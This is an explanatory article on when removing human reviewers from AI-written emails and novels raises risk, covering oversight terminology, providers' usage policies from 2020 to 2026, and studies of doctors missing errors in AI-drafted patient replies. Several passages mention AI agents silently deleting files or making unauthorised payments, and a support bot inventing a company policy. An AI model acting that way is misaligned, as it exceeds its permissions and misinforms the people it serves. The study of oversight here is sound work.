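# Automated email replies and machine-written novels without human review: when removing the reviewer raises the risk

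## What human review does before a text is sent or published

In human review, a person reads a machine-written text or a proposed action before it takes effect, and can change or stop it. Release is the moment when the text or action leaves the system and affects someone, such as when an email is sent, a novel goes on sale or a file is deleted. For most of the history of letters and fiction, the question of review hardly arose because whoever wrote the words also read them. Large language models are programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and then produce new text piece by piece. With them, a company can answer its mail, and a publisher can fill a catalogue with novels, without anyone reading the result.

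Language models are prone to hallucination, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as inaccurate or fabricated content that a system presents as factual. A hallucinated sentence usually reads as fluently as a true one, so a reader can't identify it by its style. The stakes are higher with an AI agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out several steps with tools such as email or a browser. A chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until somebody acts on it, but an agent's mistake may itself be a harmful action. The paper's examples include silently deleted files and unauthorised payments.

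### One email through a reply system

Suppose the seal on a customer's pressure cooker has worn out. She writes to a kitchenware shop to ask when the new seal she ordered will arrive, and whether she can safely use the cooker until then.

*Email as the Interface to Generative AI Models* (2025) describes systems that log in to a mailbox, classify the mail, process attachments and generate a response. Google's earlier Smart Reply, which the paper treats as a foundation of the field, only suggested complete replies. The user picked one and sent it, or ignored them all.

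Next the system searches the company's records. In *ShopEase* (2026), a design for automated customer support, one component stores customer information such as the profile and order history, and another stores earlier messages. For the pressure cooker, the search returns an order number and a delivery date, but it may return nothing about worn seals.

The model then receives the customer's message and these records, and writes a draft. It takes the delivery date directly from a record. No record covers her safety question, so the model may hallucinate an answer, such as a friendly assurance that a worn seal is safe to use for a few more weeks.

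Release is the last step. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating a model's output, the decision to use it and the execution of that decision. This separation matters for the email because nothing happens to the customer until it is sent, so a false draft that someone deletes harms nobody. A check before release can prevent the harm, while a later check can only limit it or protect the next customer.

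*ShopEase* also has an escalation component that hands a case to a person when an automatic answer would not suit it. The question about the seal should go to a person, but it will only if the software recognises it as that kind of question. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), a study of automated replies to hotel reviews, proposes two ways to divide the work. A classifier could send each review either to the model or to a human writer, or the model could draft every reply for a person to refine and finalise. If the classifier wrongly sends a review to the model, no person checks the reply. Having a person finalise every draft avoids this, but that person must divide their attention among all the replies.

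A machine-written novel is produced in much the same way. Someone enters a premise, the system keeps notes on the characters and earlier chapters, the model writes each new chapter, and the finished file goes to an online bookshop. The text has to be consistent mainly with its own earlier pages.

### Where a person can stand

A person can write the reply, with the software offering at most a suggestion, or the software can draft each reply and wait for a person to approve it. "Human in the loop" describes the second arrangement most exactly. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define a human as in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that human's contribution. They call this a gate. A human on the loop is more like a switch, because the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in to prevent, change or override what it does.

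The difference between requiring a person's approval and giving them a chance to veto can look slight. On one widely used scale of automation, a computer that acts if a human approves is at level five, and one that allows a short time for a veto before it acts is at level six. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between those two levels. In an email program, level five is a Send button and level six is an outbox that holds each message for ten minutes before sending it. If the employee goes to lunch, replies that need approval stay unsent, but the outbox sends every reply once its ten minutes are up.

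Without such a delay, a person monitoring the system has very little control over a single email, because it arrives almost as soon as the system sends it. The person can stop later replies but cannot recall one that has already been sent.

A person can also check samples afterwards. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read the records of conversations between students and an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers. Baum and Laux count such periodic checking as a delayed form of being on the loop, since it changes how the system behaves later. But it comes too late for the individual answer, and an item that no person sees before it goes out is fully automated, even if someone reads the logs carefully afterwards. If the shop instead holds a whole day's replies until an employee has looked through them, the employee can still stop any of them,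 so this counts as a check before release despite the delay.

Human oversight can also be further removed from individual messages. A manager can set limits in advance, for example by allowing the system to answer questions about delivery but never about safety. Baum and Laux think this may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to correct in the moment. A company can also combine several forms of oversight, approving refunds one by one while letting delivery dates go out unread. Saying that it "has a human in the loop" is therefore not very informative without specifying for which decisions.

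The person's position in the process also does not determine how much they contribute. Baum and Laux ask separately whether the human forms a judgement independently of the machine or through it. An employee who sees only the draft and the records the system retrieved cannot easily notice that a safety sheet is missing. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and they lose attention when they have to approve too many items (approval fatigue). In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of over a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creation tasks. Approving a finished draft seems closer to deciding than to creating, so the survey is a reason for concern about this kind of review, though it hardly measures how well such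 review works.

### Where the phrases come from

The term "human in the loop" has at least three origins, which Mitchell and colleagues trace to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In aircraft and remote-controlled machines, the loop was an actual circuit that carried information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the motors. Engineers included a human operator to prevent harm. Wilson and colleagues reproduce an early drawing by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and co-workers in which a second circuit extends the loop to the operator, who can monitor or reprogram the machine.

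In the debate on weapons, the human's task was to give permission. The U.S. Air Force wrote in its 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft that humans would increasingly be "on the loop" rather than in it, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by how much a person had to do. An in-the-loop weapon could select targets and deliver force only on a human command, an on-the-loop weapon acted under an operator who could override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needed no human input. Human Rights Watch (2013) explained in a later briefing paper that the report's term "fully autonomous weapons" also covered weapons with a nominal supervisor, if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. The same caution about nominal supervision applies well beyond weapons.

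Machine learning gave the phrase another sense, in which a human labels examples or rates outputs and the system learns from those labels and ratings. The human doesn't need to stop anything, and Wilson and colleagues point out that learning loops are not designed to provide oversight.

The same words can refer to prevention, permission or teaching, so a company that provides only one can sound as though it provides all three. Wilson and colleagues call this use of language "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They would drop the loop metaphor for decision systems, since a decision about a customer does not normally return to the source of its information. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) keep the term "human in the loop" in *Humans in the Loop*. They apply it to any individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision, including people who could merely have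 intervened and people who had no real influence, because lawmakers often use it that loosely.

### Four jobs in one person

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons to include a human in an automated decision. Some have little to do with accuracy, such as preserving jobs or showing respect to the person affected. Four functions of human review matter most for texts sent to readers and customers.

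The most obvious purpose of review is to catch errors. These include plain mistakes, such as a wrong delivery date, and statements that are true in general but wrong in the case at hand, as when the customer owns a model that the manufacturer has recalled. In Michigan, the unemployment agency's computer system flagged people for fraud, sent automated questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, and began to take money from wages and tax refunds if no reply came. An audit found that 93% of these fully automated findings were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that the share was 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. This was not an experiment, and the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest, so the gap is not a reliable estimate of the effect of review. It does suggest that reviewers can remove many errors and still miss many others.

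Authorising an action is a separate job from checking facts. A reply to the cooker's owner might contain no false statements but offer her a free replacement cooker. Fact-checking the reply will not establish whether the shop wants to make that offer.

Someone must also be responsible for the result. Crootof and colleagues argue that the human in the loop can fairly be held responsible if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A reviewer who lacks these becomes what other scholars call a "liability sponge", taking the blame for choices made elsewhere. An employee who approves four hundred drafts an hour would be an example.

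Finally, the reviewer feeds corrections back. Each edited draft shows where the system failed. After the third correction about worn seals, for example, someone may add the missing safety sheet to the records. This feedback is less reliable when the reviewer reads carelessly. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if a developer treats approvals as evidence of success, a tired reviewer's hasty approvals can train a system to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

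Removing the reviewer removes all four jobs at once, which is easy to overlook when a company has measured only one of them. Suppose a shop drops its reviewer after a test shows that unreviewed drafts contain no more errors than reviewed ones. The test is evidence that the shop loses no accuracy, but it doesn't establish who now decides whether customers get free cookers.

Feedback is probably the easiest of the reviewer's jobs to replace, because sampling the logs, as the tutors did, yields much of the same information. Software can do part of the error-catching, such as comparing the delivery date in a draft with the one in the record. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks of this sort for properties that need no judgement. They also note that open-ended text often has no single correct answer to check against, which is the problem with checking the advice about the seal. Limits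 set in advance can replace case-by-case permission if someone foresaw the case, but nobody can list every possible sequence of actions an agent might take.

Answering for the result is the hardest part of the reviewer's job to hand over to software, which cannot apologise meaningfully or pay compensation. That duty has to pass to another person or organisation, such as the provider (the company that makes the model) or the deployer (the person or organisation that uses it). Either can accept responsibility without reading the emails, but the customer then needs a way to reach someone with the power to put things right.

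### What makes the loss matter

A missing reviewer sometimes matters little. Wilson and colleagues recount that the British government's 2023 white paper on AI compared a chatbot that needs little human oversight with a healthcare system that only makes recommendations to a human. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners about AI in software work and similarly concluded that the same degree of autonomy can be healthy in one organisation and pathological in another. Four properties of the text and its setting explain much of the difference, and they also help determine whether review is worthwhile.

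A single faulty text can do minor or serious harm. In an email reply, a wrong delivery date can make a customer wait at home for an afternoon, and wrong advice about a product's seal could lead to her being scalded. The typical fault in a novel is harmless: a character who died in chapter four reappears in chapter nine, and the reader is annoyed. But a novel that gives a murderer the name of a real, living person can damage that person's reputation as badly as a newspaper could.

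The risk also depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the effect. The shop can send a correction within the hour, but this helps only if the customer reads it before she cooks. A publisher can fix the tea scene in the ebook for later buyers, but not in copies already printed.

The number of items that go out before anyone notices an error may matter more than either. If the records lack a safety sheet, an automated email system can give the same false reassurance to every customer who asks about a seal. Customers seldom complain about a reply that told them what they hoped to hear, so the error may continue for weeks. A human reviewer limits the damage by slowing output, a role that Crootof and colleagues call friction. A single bad novel reaches its buyers gradually, and their reviews warn others, but a producer who uses the same instructions for a hundred titles can repeat one fault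 in all of them before the first review appears.

The last property is whether the recipient chose to receive the text. The cooker's owner chose to write to the shop, but she did not choose to have a machine answer, and she has every reason to treat the reply as the shop's own word. Someone who receives an unprompted email from an AI agent had even less choice. The reader of a novel picks it, can usually try a sample, and can stop after ten pages. These choices protect the reader against bad prose, especially if the seller discloses how the book was produced, but they do not protect the living person who shares the murderer's name.

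## How model providers made human review a condition of use, from 2020 to today

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 through an API, which let customers' software send text to the model and receive a continuation. OpenAI could not control how people used a model they had downloaded, but it could cut off an API customer at any time, so it could set conditions of use in advance.

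OpenAI (2020) described a "production review" that every application had to pass before it went live. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI currently supported that kind of use, how open-ended the application was, how risky it was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were.

OpenAI raised human review under its question about open-endedness. It regarded an application as open-ended if it allowed "frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text via arbitrary prompts", and thought such applications especially easy to misuse. It said developers could make generative uses safer by keeping a human in the loop, restricting access, limiting the length of inputs and outputs, holding the model to certain topics, filtering or otherwise processing the text, and monitoring use. A website that writes an article about anything its visitors type in has few of these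 constraints. The kitchenware shop's email system has more, because the shop writes the instructions and each customer gets one reply, so OpenAI would probably have objected less to its lack of a reviewer.

Developers could apparently use other safeguards instead of a human reviewer. In March 2021 OpenAI gave rate limits, user verification and testing, "or" human-in-the-loop requirements as examples of what it required before launch. GPT-3 was by then producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through 120,000 words in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI would have needed 37,500 readers to check everything. Its staff could review applications, but deployers and their users had to check the output.

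These early rules required human review to limit deliberate misuse, rather than to catch mistakes such as a wrong delivery date. OpenAI was most worried about customers who would use the model for spam, harassment or deception. A spammer who had to read every message would still send the false ones, but would send fewer messages because reading takes time.

### What the guidelines of 2021 restricted

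OpenAI also published use case guidelines. In *Exploring GPT-3*, Tingiris (2021) advised developers to read them before investing much time in an app, but added that only the review would settle whether OpenAI allowed it. According to Shevlane's summary, the guidelines prohibited applications that posted content on social media or news websites, and those that dealt with people in sensitive settings such as psychiatry or credit checks. In February 2021, OpenAI clarified that generators of tweets and Instagram posts were not allowed, according to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2026).

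For articles, OpenAI relied heavily on length limits. According to the limits developers quoted in *Content Completer requirements library*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a tool could generate no more than 30 tokens, or about two sentences, on a topic the user chose. (A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.) A length limit partly substitutes for human review, since someone who receives two sentences at a time will usually read them. At that rate an 80,000-word novel would take thousands of requests, so the tool could help a novelist with a difficult sentence but could hardly write the book unattended.

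The limit also hindered harmless uses. A developer in *What are you building with GPT-3* (2021) abandoned a tool for Polish product descriptions, about 80% finished, because its outputs were four times the permitted length. Others on the forum complained that an established competitor could generate whole paragraphs. OpenAI publicly attributed such differences to some older approvals and its work with selected partners.

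Human review could make an otherwise forbidden use permissible. In *Discrepency on Usage Guidelines*, a developer pointed out that OpenAI encouraged tools for writing articles but disapproved of tools that wrote much of a video's script. Someone who appears to have worked at OpenAI replied that assistive script writing was fine with a human in the loop.

The rules on email mainly concerned spam, which OpenAI (2021) defined as "unsolicited bulk content". The cooker's owner wrote to the shop first, so a reply to her was not spam. But the rules would have barred the shop from passing the reply off as an employee's work. In *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, a developer named Harish asked whether the label "AI" was enough. The answer was that an app need not name OpenAI but must not mislead users into thinking a human had written the responses.

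An early rule also restricted unreviewed actions. A developer in *Questions on Usage Guidelines* quoted it as a rule against "automated execution of model-generated code". A faulty program has no effect until it is run, just as a draft email has no effect until it is sent.

OpenAI allowed some fiction to reach readers without human review. In the online game AI Dungeon, the player guides a story and GPT-3 continues it. Shevlane recounts that in April 2021 OpenAI's monitoring detected players generating sexually explicit stories about children, and OpenAI asked the game's makers for a filter. Players then complained that the filter also caught innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". A human editor would have recognized that such phrases were harmless, but could not have reviewed the text as fast as the game produced it.

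### AI21's hundred-person rule

The Israeli company AI21 let developers launch applications built on its language models without prior approval if they followed its guidelines. AI21's *Responsible use* was unusually exact about review, barring developers from automatically posting model-written content, "without human intervention", to any public website or platform where more than 100 people might see it.

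AI21 illustrated the rule with three cases. A developer could build a bot for a team's seven-person channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. A Twitter bot was acceptable only if a human checked each tweet before it was posted. A customer service bot could talk to any number of people, as long as it talked to each one separately.

AI21 did not explain why it chose 100, but the examples suggest it was concerned with how many people would read each text. A false tweet can mislead thousands of people, who may pass it on, while a false chat reply misleads one customer. That customer can ask a follow-up question and knows she is talking to a machine, because AI21 required developers to make that clear.

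This reasoning holds for isolated errors but not for repeated ones. Suppose the kitchenware shop's bot talks to 5,000 customers a month and 2% of them ask about worn seals. If the safety sheet is missing from its records, about 100 people a month, or 1,200 a year, could receive the same false reassurance. The bot might word its answers differently and get some right, but the missing sheet affects them all. AI21 would have allowed these replies without a reviewer, yet it would have required someone to check a single public post with 150 readers. The software company Cursor's support bot later invented a company policy in this kind of private correspondence.

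Only the customer sees a private reply, so there is also no stranger who repairs pressure cookers to point out the mistake, as there might be under a public post. She has no way of knowing that a hundred others received the same advice.

AI21 partly addressed this by requiring developers whose applications had more than 100 users a month to give those users a way to report harmful text, and to monitor and respond to the reports. The threshold counted everyone who used the application, so it included people who used it for private chats. But the rule relied on complaints, and users seldom complain about reassuring answers.

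The rule had odd results for other kinds of text. Read literally, it did not require anyone to check a newsletter emailed to 10,000 subscribers, because the newsletter did not appear on a public website. A novel in an online bookshop needed human intervention before publication, since more than 100 people might see it on the site even if only a dozen bought it. AI21 made clear that intervention meant checking the text in the case of a tweet, but left open whether the person uploading a 300-page novel had to read it.

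### A person to answer for the book

OpenAI covered books in a separate policy for users who wanted to publish GPT-3's output. The *Sharing & publication policy* required anyone posting outputs on social media to "manually review each generation", attribute it to themselves or their company, and label it as AI-generated in a way no user could miss.

OpenAI also required an author publishing a book or a collection of stories to put a name to it and disclose the AI's part, for instance in a foreword explaining who had drafted and who had edited the text. Its policy said that "it is a human who must take ultimate responsibility for the content being published". OpenAI offered a sample statement, to be used only if accurate, in which the author said they had reviewed, edited and revised the text.

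OpenAI's conditions for books did not separately require authors to read every page. The company seems to have assumed they would, because its policy covered writing "created in part" with its model and barred authors from presenting such text as wholly the work of a human or of an AI. A novel generated by a program from a one-line premise, with no human reader, hardly fits that description. Its publisher could still accept responsibility for it, but could not truthfully use OpenAI's sample statement.

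OpenAI had reason to ask for disclosure as well as review. Shevlane describes how Liam Porr, a Berkeley student, used GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 to write self-help blog posts, about one a day for two weeks. Porr supplied a title, a summary and the opening sentences, chose among five to ten versions, and edited very little. One post reached the top of the forum Hacker News. Because Porr selected every post before publishing it, the posts were not fully automated, but he still deceived readers to show that the posts could pass as human writing. Porr ended the experiment himself, and OpenAI had not intervened.

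OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) made the publication policy part of its contract with business customers, but it was still hard for OpenAI to know whether anyone followed the rules, such as whether an author had read every chapter of a machine-written novel. Law Insider's *OpenAI's Terms of Service*, a commentary on the company's contract language, found that the sharing rules had "little to no enforceability".

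### The loosening of 2022

OpenAI removed most of its advance checks within a year. According to its change log, it simplified its guidelines for copywriting and articles in January 2022. By late October developers no longer had to wait for approval. The registration form told them they could launch as soon as they submitted it, if they complied with the policies. OpenAI called the new approach "outcomes-based" in the log, which presumably meant judging an application more by its effects than by features such as output length. On November 9 it ended registration and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring for violations.

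OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives some of the reasons for the company's conditions of use. OpenAI had expected propagandists to generate long misleading articles, so it capped output length. When it piloted longer texts, it found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. It came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger. It had also stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products.

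This is decent evidence that length limits are a poor defence against misuse, although OpenAI published no figures from the pilot. It has little bearing on whether a person needs to review a text. The pilot measured policy violations, and a well-meaning shop that sends false advice about a seal may not violate any policy. OpenAI wrote that fully automated copywriting could benefit the people producing it and still be bad for the information ecosystem.

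Three months after registration ended, *Real-Life Not-Exactly-Networking AI Use Case* (2023) described a fully automated email system for answering strangers who kept offering to write guest posts for a blog. A script fetched each offer from a folder, had GPT-3 compose a reply in a set style, and sent it. The script's writer received a blind copy of every reply, but only to judge its quality afterwards. The system was fairly harmless, since the worst likely result was that a stranger wasted some time. Much the same script would have answered the question about the seal if it had been pointed at a customer service folder.

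Commercial products were heading the same way. In a customer story about the email program Superhuman, OpenAI described users choosing among several AI-drafted replies and sending one instantly. The story also described a near future in which agents would answer email automatically.

### What a person must still review in late 2026

As model providers dropped the checks on articles and posts, they shifted the requirement for human review to fields where an error could seriously harm someone. In its change log for February 2023, OpenAI already listed more specific guidance for high-risk industries. In the version of its policies in force since November 20, 2026, OpenAI prohibits "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include medicine, law, employment, housing, insurance, credit, education and migration.

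OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) had the phrase "high-stakes decisions" in the same place. The newer wording also covers transactions, submissions and any other step with serious consequences for someone, such as for their safety, rights or access to essential services. This matters for AI agents because an agent that submits a visa application might leave the decision to an official, but a wrong entry could still lead the official to refuse the visa.

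OpenAI separately prohibits anyone from building or offering an AI tool that gives others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". That could mean the professional reads every answer, but a company might argue that it is enough for a doctor to design the system and check samples.

Under these rules, the shop can send a reply about a delivery date without anyone reading it first. The advice about the seal is a harder case because it concerns a customer's safety. OpenAI lists "product safety components" among the sensitive areas, but it is unclear whether answering a customer's question counts as a high-stakes action in that area. A cautious shop would send the question to an employee.

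Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts its requirements in a similar way. Its *Usage Policy* has prohibitions for everyone and additional requirements for uses with an elevated risk of harm. According to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, the version effective November 12, 2026 requires "qualified human-in-the-loop review" when a model makes recommendations in fields such as law, medicine, finance, insurance, housing and employment. Businesses must also disclose their use of AI and have separate safety controls. An earlier version required a qualified professional in the field to review content for consumers "prior to dissemination" and held the business responsible for its accuracy.

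The word "qualified" matters because an ordinary support employee may be unable to tell good legal advice from bad. But Anthropic clarified in its August 2025 *Usage policy update* that the high-risk requirements apply to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. A firm that sends an AI-written contract summary to a law office therefore doesn't need to have a lawyer check it first. This is reasonable if the law office checks the summary itself, but risky if its staff assume the sender already has.

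Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) holds all uses of agents to the same usage policy. The *Responsible use guidelines* from Ai2, an American research institute, forbid feeding a model's output into larger systems that influence decisions or policies without a human in the loop. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* use the looser phrase "human-directed" for the campaign work they permit. The phrase is looser because a person can direct a mailing of a thousand emails without reading any of them.

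Model providers' review requirements are contractual and separate from any review duties imposed by law. OpenAI's usage policies don't define "human review", and they set no minimum time per item or share of faulty items that a reviewer must catch. An employee who approves four hundred drafts an hour might meet the requirement as written while catching very few faults.

The human review requirements no longer cover novels. OpenAI's usage policies for 2026 do not require anyone to read a work of fiction before it goes on sale. They do prohibit defamation, so a publisher may not use the model to write a novel that falsely presents a real, living person as a murderer. But if nobody reads the manuscript, the publisher may learn of the false portrayal only when that person complains.

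## AI-drafted replies to patients: what doctors catch and what they miss

OpenAI and Anthropic both list medicine among the fields where a person must review a model's output, though OpenAI's policy doesn't specify how many faults the reviewer must catch. Researchers have studied reviewers' ability to catch faults more closely in messages to patients than in any other kind of email. American clinicians have worked with AI-drafted replies since 2023, and several hospitals have recorded what clinicians did with the drafts.

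### How a draft reaches the clinician

Most American health systems let patients message their care team through a patient portal, a secure website or app connected to the hospital's electronic health record. Message volume rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians often answer these messages outside working hours.

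In Epic's medical record software, patient messages arrive in an inbox called the In-Basket. A language model drafts a reply, which the clinician sees below the patient's message. The clinician can choose "Start with Draft" to edit the model's text or "Start Blank Reply" to begin with an empty page. There is strictly a human in the loop, because no reply goes out until the clinician sends it, but the clinician can send the draft unchanged. The patient then receives the model's words as the answer of someone who knows her case. In California, she may not learn that a model wrote them, because the state's law on AI disclaimers in patient messages exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed.

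The model may have much less information about the patient than the clinician has. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Ohio State University of Epic's tool, which then ran on GPT-3.5. For general messages, the model had access to the patient's name, age, pharmacy, allergies and future appointments. It had access to medication lists and recent test results only for clerical requests, such as paperwork or refills. The hospital set these limits because of privacy, cost and processing time. The model therefore drafted replies about new symptoms without the patient's medication list.

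Two physicians reviewed 201 drafts from the trial and found that 44.3% had faults in the information they gave. Among the faulty replies to general messages, the most common problem was that the draft didn't address what the patient needed to know, and about a fifth gave wrong information. Two of the six physicians who volunteered for the trial left early. The other four all voted against adopting the tool, because reviewing and editing its drafts added to their mental effort.

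### The danger of an unedited draft

The best-known estimate of the danger comes from a 2023 experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, reported in *The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4 invent 100 cancer patients, each with a question about a symptom, and an oncologist edited the cases to make them realistic. Six radiation oncologists first wrote their own answers to the questions, then edited replies drafted by GPT-4 until they considered them fit to send.

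Each oncologist assessed 26 cases, and some cases went to two of them, so the 100 drafts received 156 assessments. In 11 assessments (7.1%), the oncologist thought the draft posed a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, and in one more (0.6%), a risk of death. These percentages are shares of assessments, although the announcement from Mass General Brigham, the hospital's parent organisation, presents them as shares of drafts. The oncologists judged the draft safe in 82.1% of assessments and good enough to send without editing in 58.3%.

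Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the situation was. GPT-4 seldom got the medical facts wrong, but it failed to tell some patients to seek care immediately. Every sentence in such a reply can be true, so a reviewer who checks only for accuracy would approve it, and the patient would stay at home.

The oncologists shortened the drafts only slightly, from an average of 169 words to 160, whereas the replies they wrote themselves averaged 34. The content of the edited replies was also closer to GPT-4's drafts than to the doctors' own replies. With the drafts, agreement between doctors rose from 0.10 to 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

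Chen, Guevara and colleagues suspect that the doctors had adopted the model's assessment of the patient instead of using its text to express their own. Time pressure may also explain part of this, since a busy doctor may leave out a helpful explanation but gladly keep one that a model has already written. Even then, the greater agreement is a risk, because doctors who start from the same mistaken draft are more likely to make the same mistake.

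The study involved no real patients, and the severity ratings are opinions about what might have happened. GPT-4 is also several generations old. The 7% figure is best read as an estimate for one early model answering cancer questions, where a missed emergency can be fatal.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

The Boston experiment did not produce a catch rate, which is the share of faulty drafts that a reviewer notices and corrects before release. Joshua Biro and colleagues measured one in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area and gave each one 18 messages from fictitious patients, with AI-drafted replies to review, edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained planted errors.

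Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists four AI drafts with errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

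Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of the experiment for clinicians. On average, a physician missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only five physicians flagged the reply about the sick child. One physician corrected all four drafts, and each of the other 19 sent at least one reply with an error.

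Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 missed the error in each draft, so at least four must have edited it without correcting the error. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful reading would overestimate how well its clinicians review drafts.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy, 75% empathetic and 70% accurate, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. Fifteen (75%) considered the drafts safe to use, but at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a faulty one. Surveying reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor substitute for testing them on drafts with known errors. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts had made the physicians less vigilant.

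The experiment was small. If 13 out of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The average also depends on which four errors the researchers chose. An error that is easier to spot, such as greeting the patient by the wrong name, would probably have raised the catch rate.

The experiment also can't show how far the drafts caused the misses. Every physician worked from drafts, so there is no way to tell how many would have overlooked the child's condition when writing the reply themselves. The misspelled medicine is a clearer case, since that error was in the draft and a physician only had to remove it. The patients were also invented. Some physicians may have read less carefully because nobody could be hurt, and others more carefully because researchers were watching.

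Doctors have done much better at checking clinical notes made by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review of such notes. This is probably because a clinician checking a note can compare it with their memory of the conversation. A physician reading a draft reply has no such original and must work out the right answer independently. Even in notes, omissions can be particularly hard to spot.

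### Which drafts clinicians turn down

Clinicians begin their review of an AI draft by deciding whether to use it at all, and they usually don't. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) draws on audit logs, the automatic record of who clicked what, for 75 healthcare professionals at a large health system in New York City. Between October 2023 and August 2024, they used 19.4% of the drafts. Better instructions to the model raised the share from 12% to 20%. Physicians preferred short drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

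Low use of AI drafts was typical of the period. Hu and colleagues examined 23 studies, seven of them in live record systems, and found that average use was no higher than 20% in the trials that reported it. In one of the live trials, clinicians used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

That is far below the 35% to 45% who sent Biro's faulty drafts untouched, but Biro's physicians were asked to review and edit drafts, whereas a clinician at work can ignore the draft and write a new reply. Biro's catch rate therefore applies most directly to drafts that a clinician has already chosen to start from, which were a minority in these trials.

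Clinicians seem to reject the worse drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used an automated checker built on a language model to look for errors in drafted replies to 1,570 real messages from Stanford's health system. Clinicians had used 132 of the drafts. The checker found 0.27 errors per used draft, about 60% fewer than the 0.69 per discarded draft. Discarded drafts had larger shares of incomplete answers, information from the wrong patient's chart and wrong names in the greeting.

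Subtler faults showed a different pattern. Missed needs for more urgent care and missing instructions on what to do if the patient got worse each made up a slightly larger share of the errors in drafts that clinicians used than in drafts they discarded. This fits what happened with Biro's blood clot and sick child, but the evidence is very weak. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, and the largest of these increases was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two errors at most. The evidence for the overall gap between used and discarded drafts is much stronger.

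The checker might replace a human reviewer, or at least assist one. For each draft, it could use up to five similar past messages and the replies clinicians had sent. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues compared its labels with a physician's on 100 messages. It found 59 of the 102 specific errors the physician had marked, and raised 75 false alarms. Without the past messages and replies, it found only 30 of the errors. It was weakest on breaches of local working practice, which staff may know but not have written down. It could direct a clinician's attention to suspicious drafts, but on these figures it would let many faulty ones through if it replaced the clinician.

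Because clinicians use so few of the drafts, a hospital that removed the reviewer would send the large majority that clinicians now pass over, including those with another patient's data. Many of these drafts are harmless, since a clinician may ignore one because it is too long or because typing two sentences is quicker. But some messages need no answer. In New York, the tool drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of the messages never received a response.

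### Whether review leaves any time saved

Hospitals adopted drafting tools to reduce clinicians' workload, and careful review of the drafts works against that purpose. In the New York logs, turnaround was 6.76% shorter with AI drafts, even though clinicians took slightly more steps in the inbox. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds per message and cautions that the mental effort of reviewing drafts may offset it.

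Twenty seconds is short compared with the time it takes to check a draft. A clinician reading at 250 words a minute needs about 40 seconds to read a draft as long as GPT-4's in the Boston experiment, before comparing it with the patient's chart. Writing 34 words by hand may be quicker. A clinician can always save time by reading less closely, but an audit log would record that as greater efficiency.

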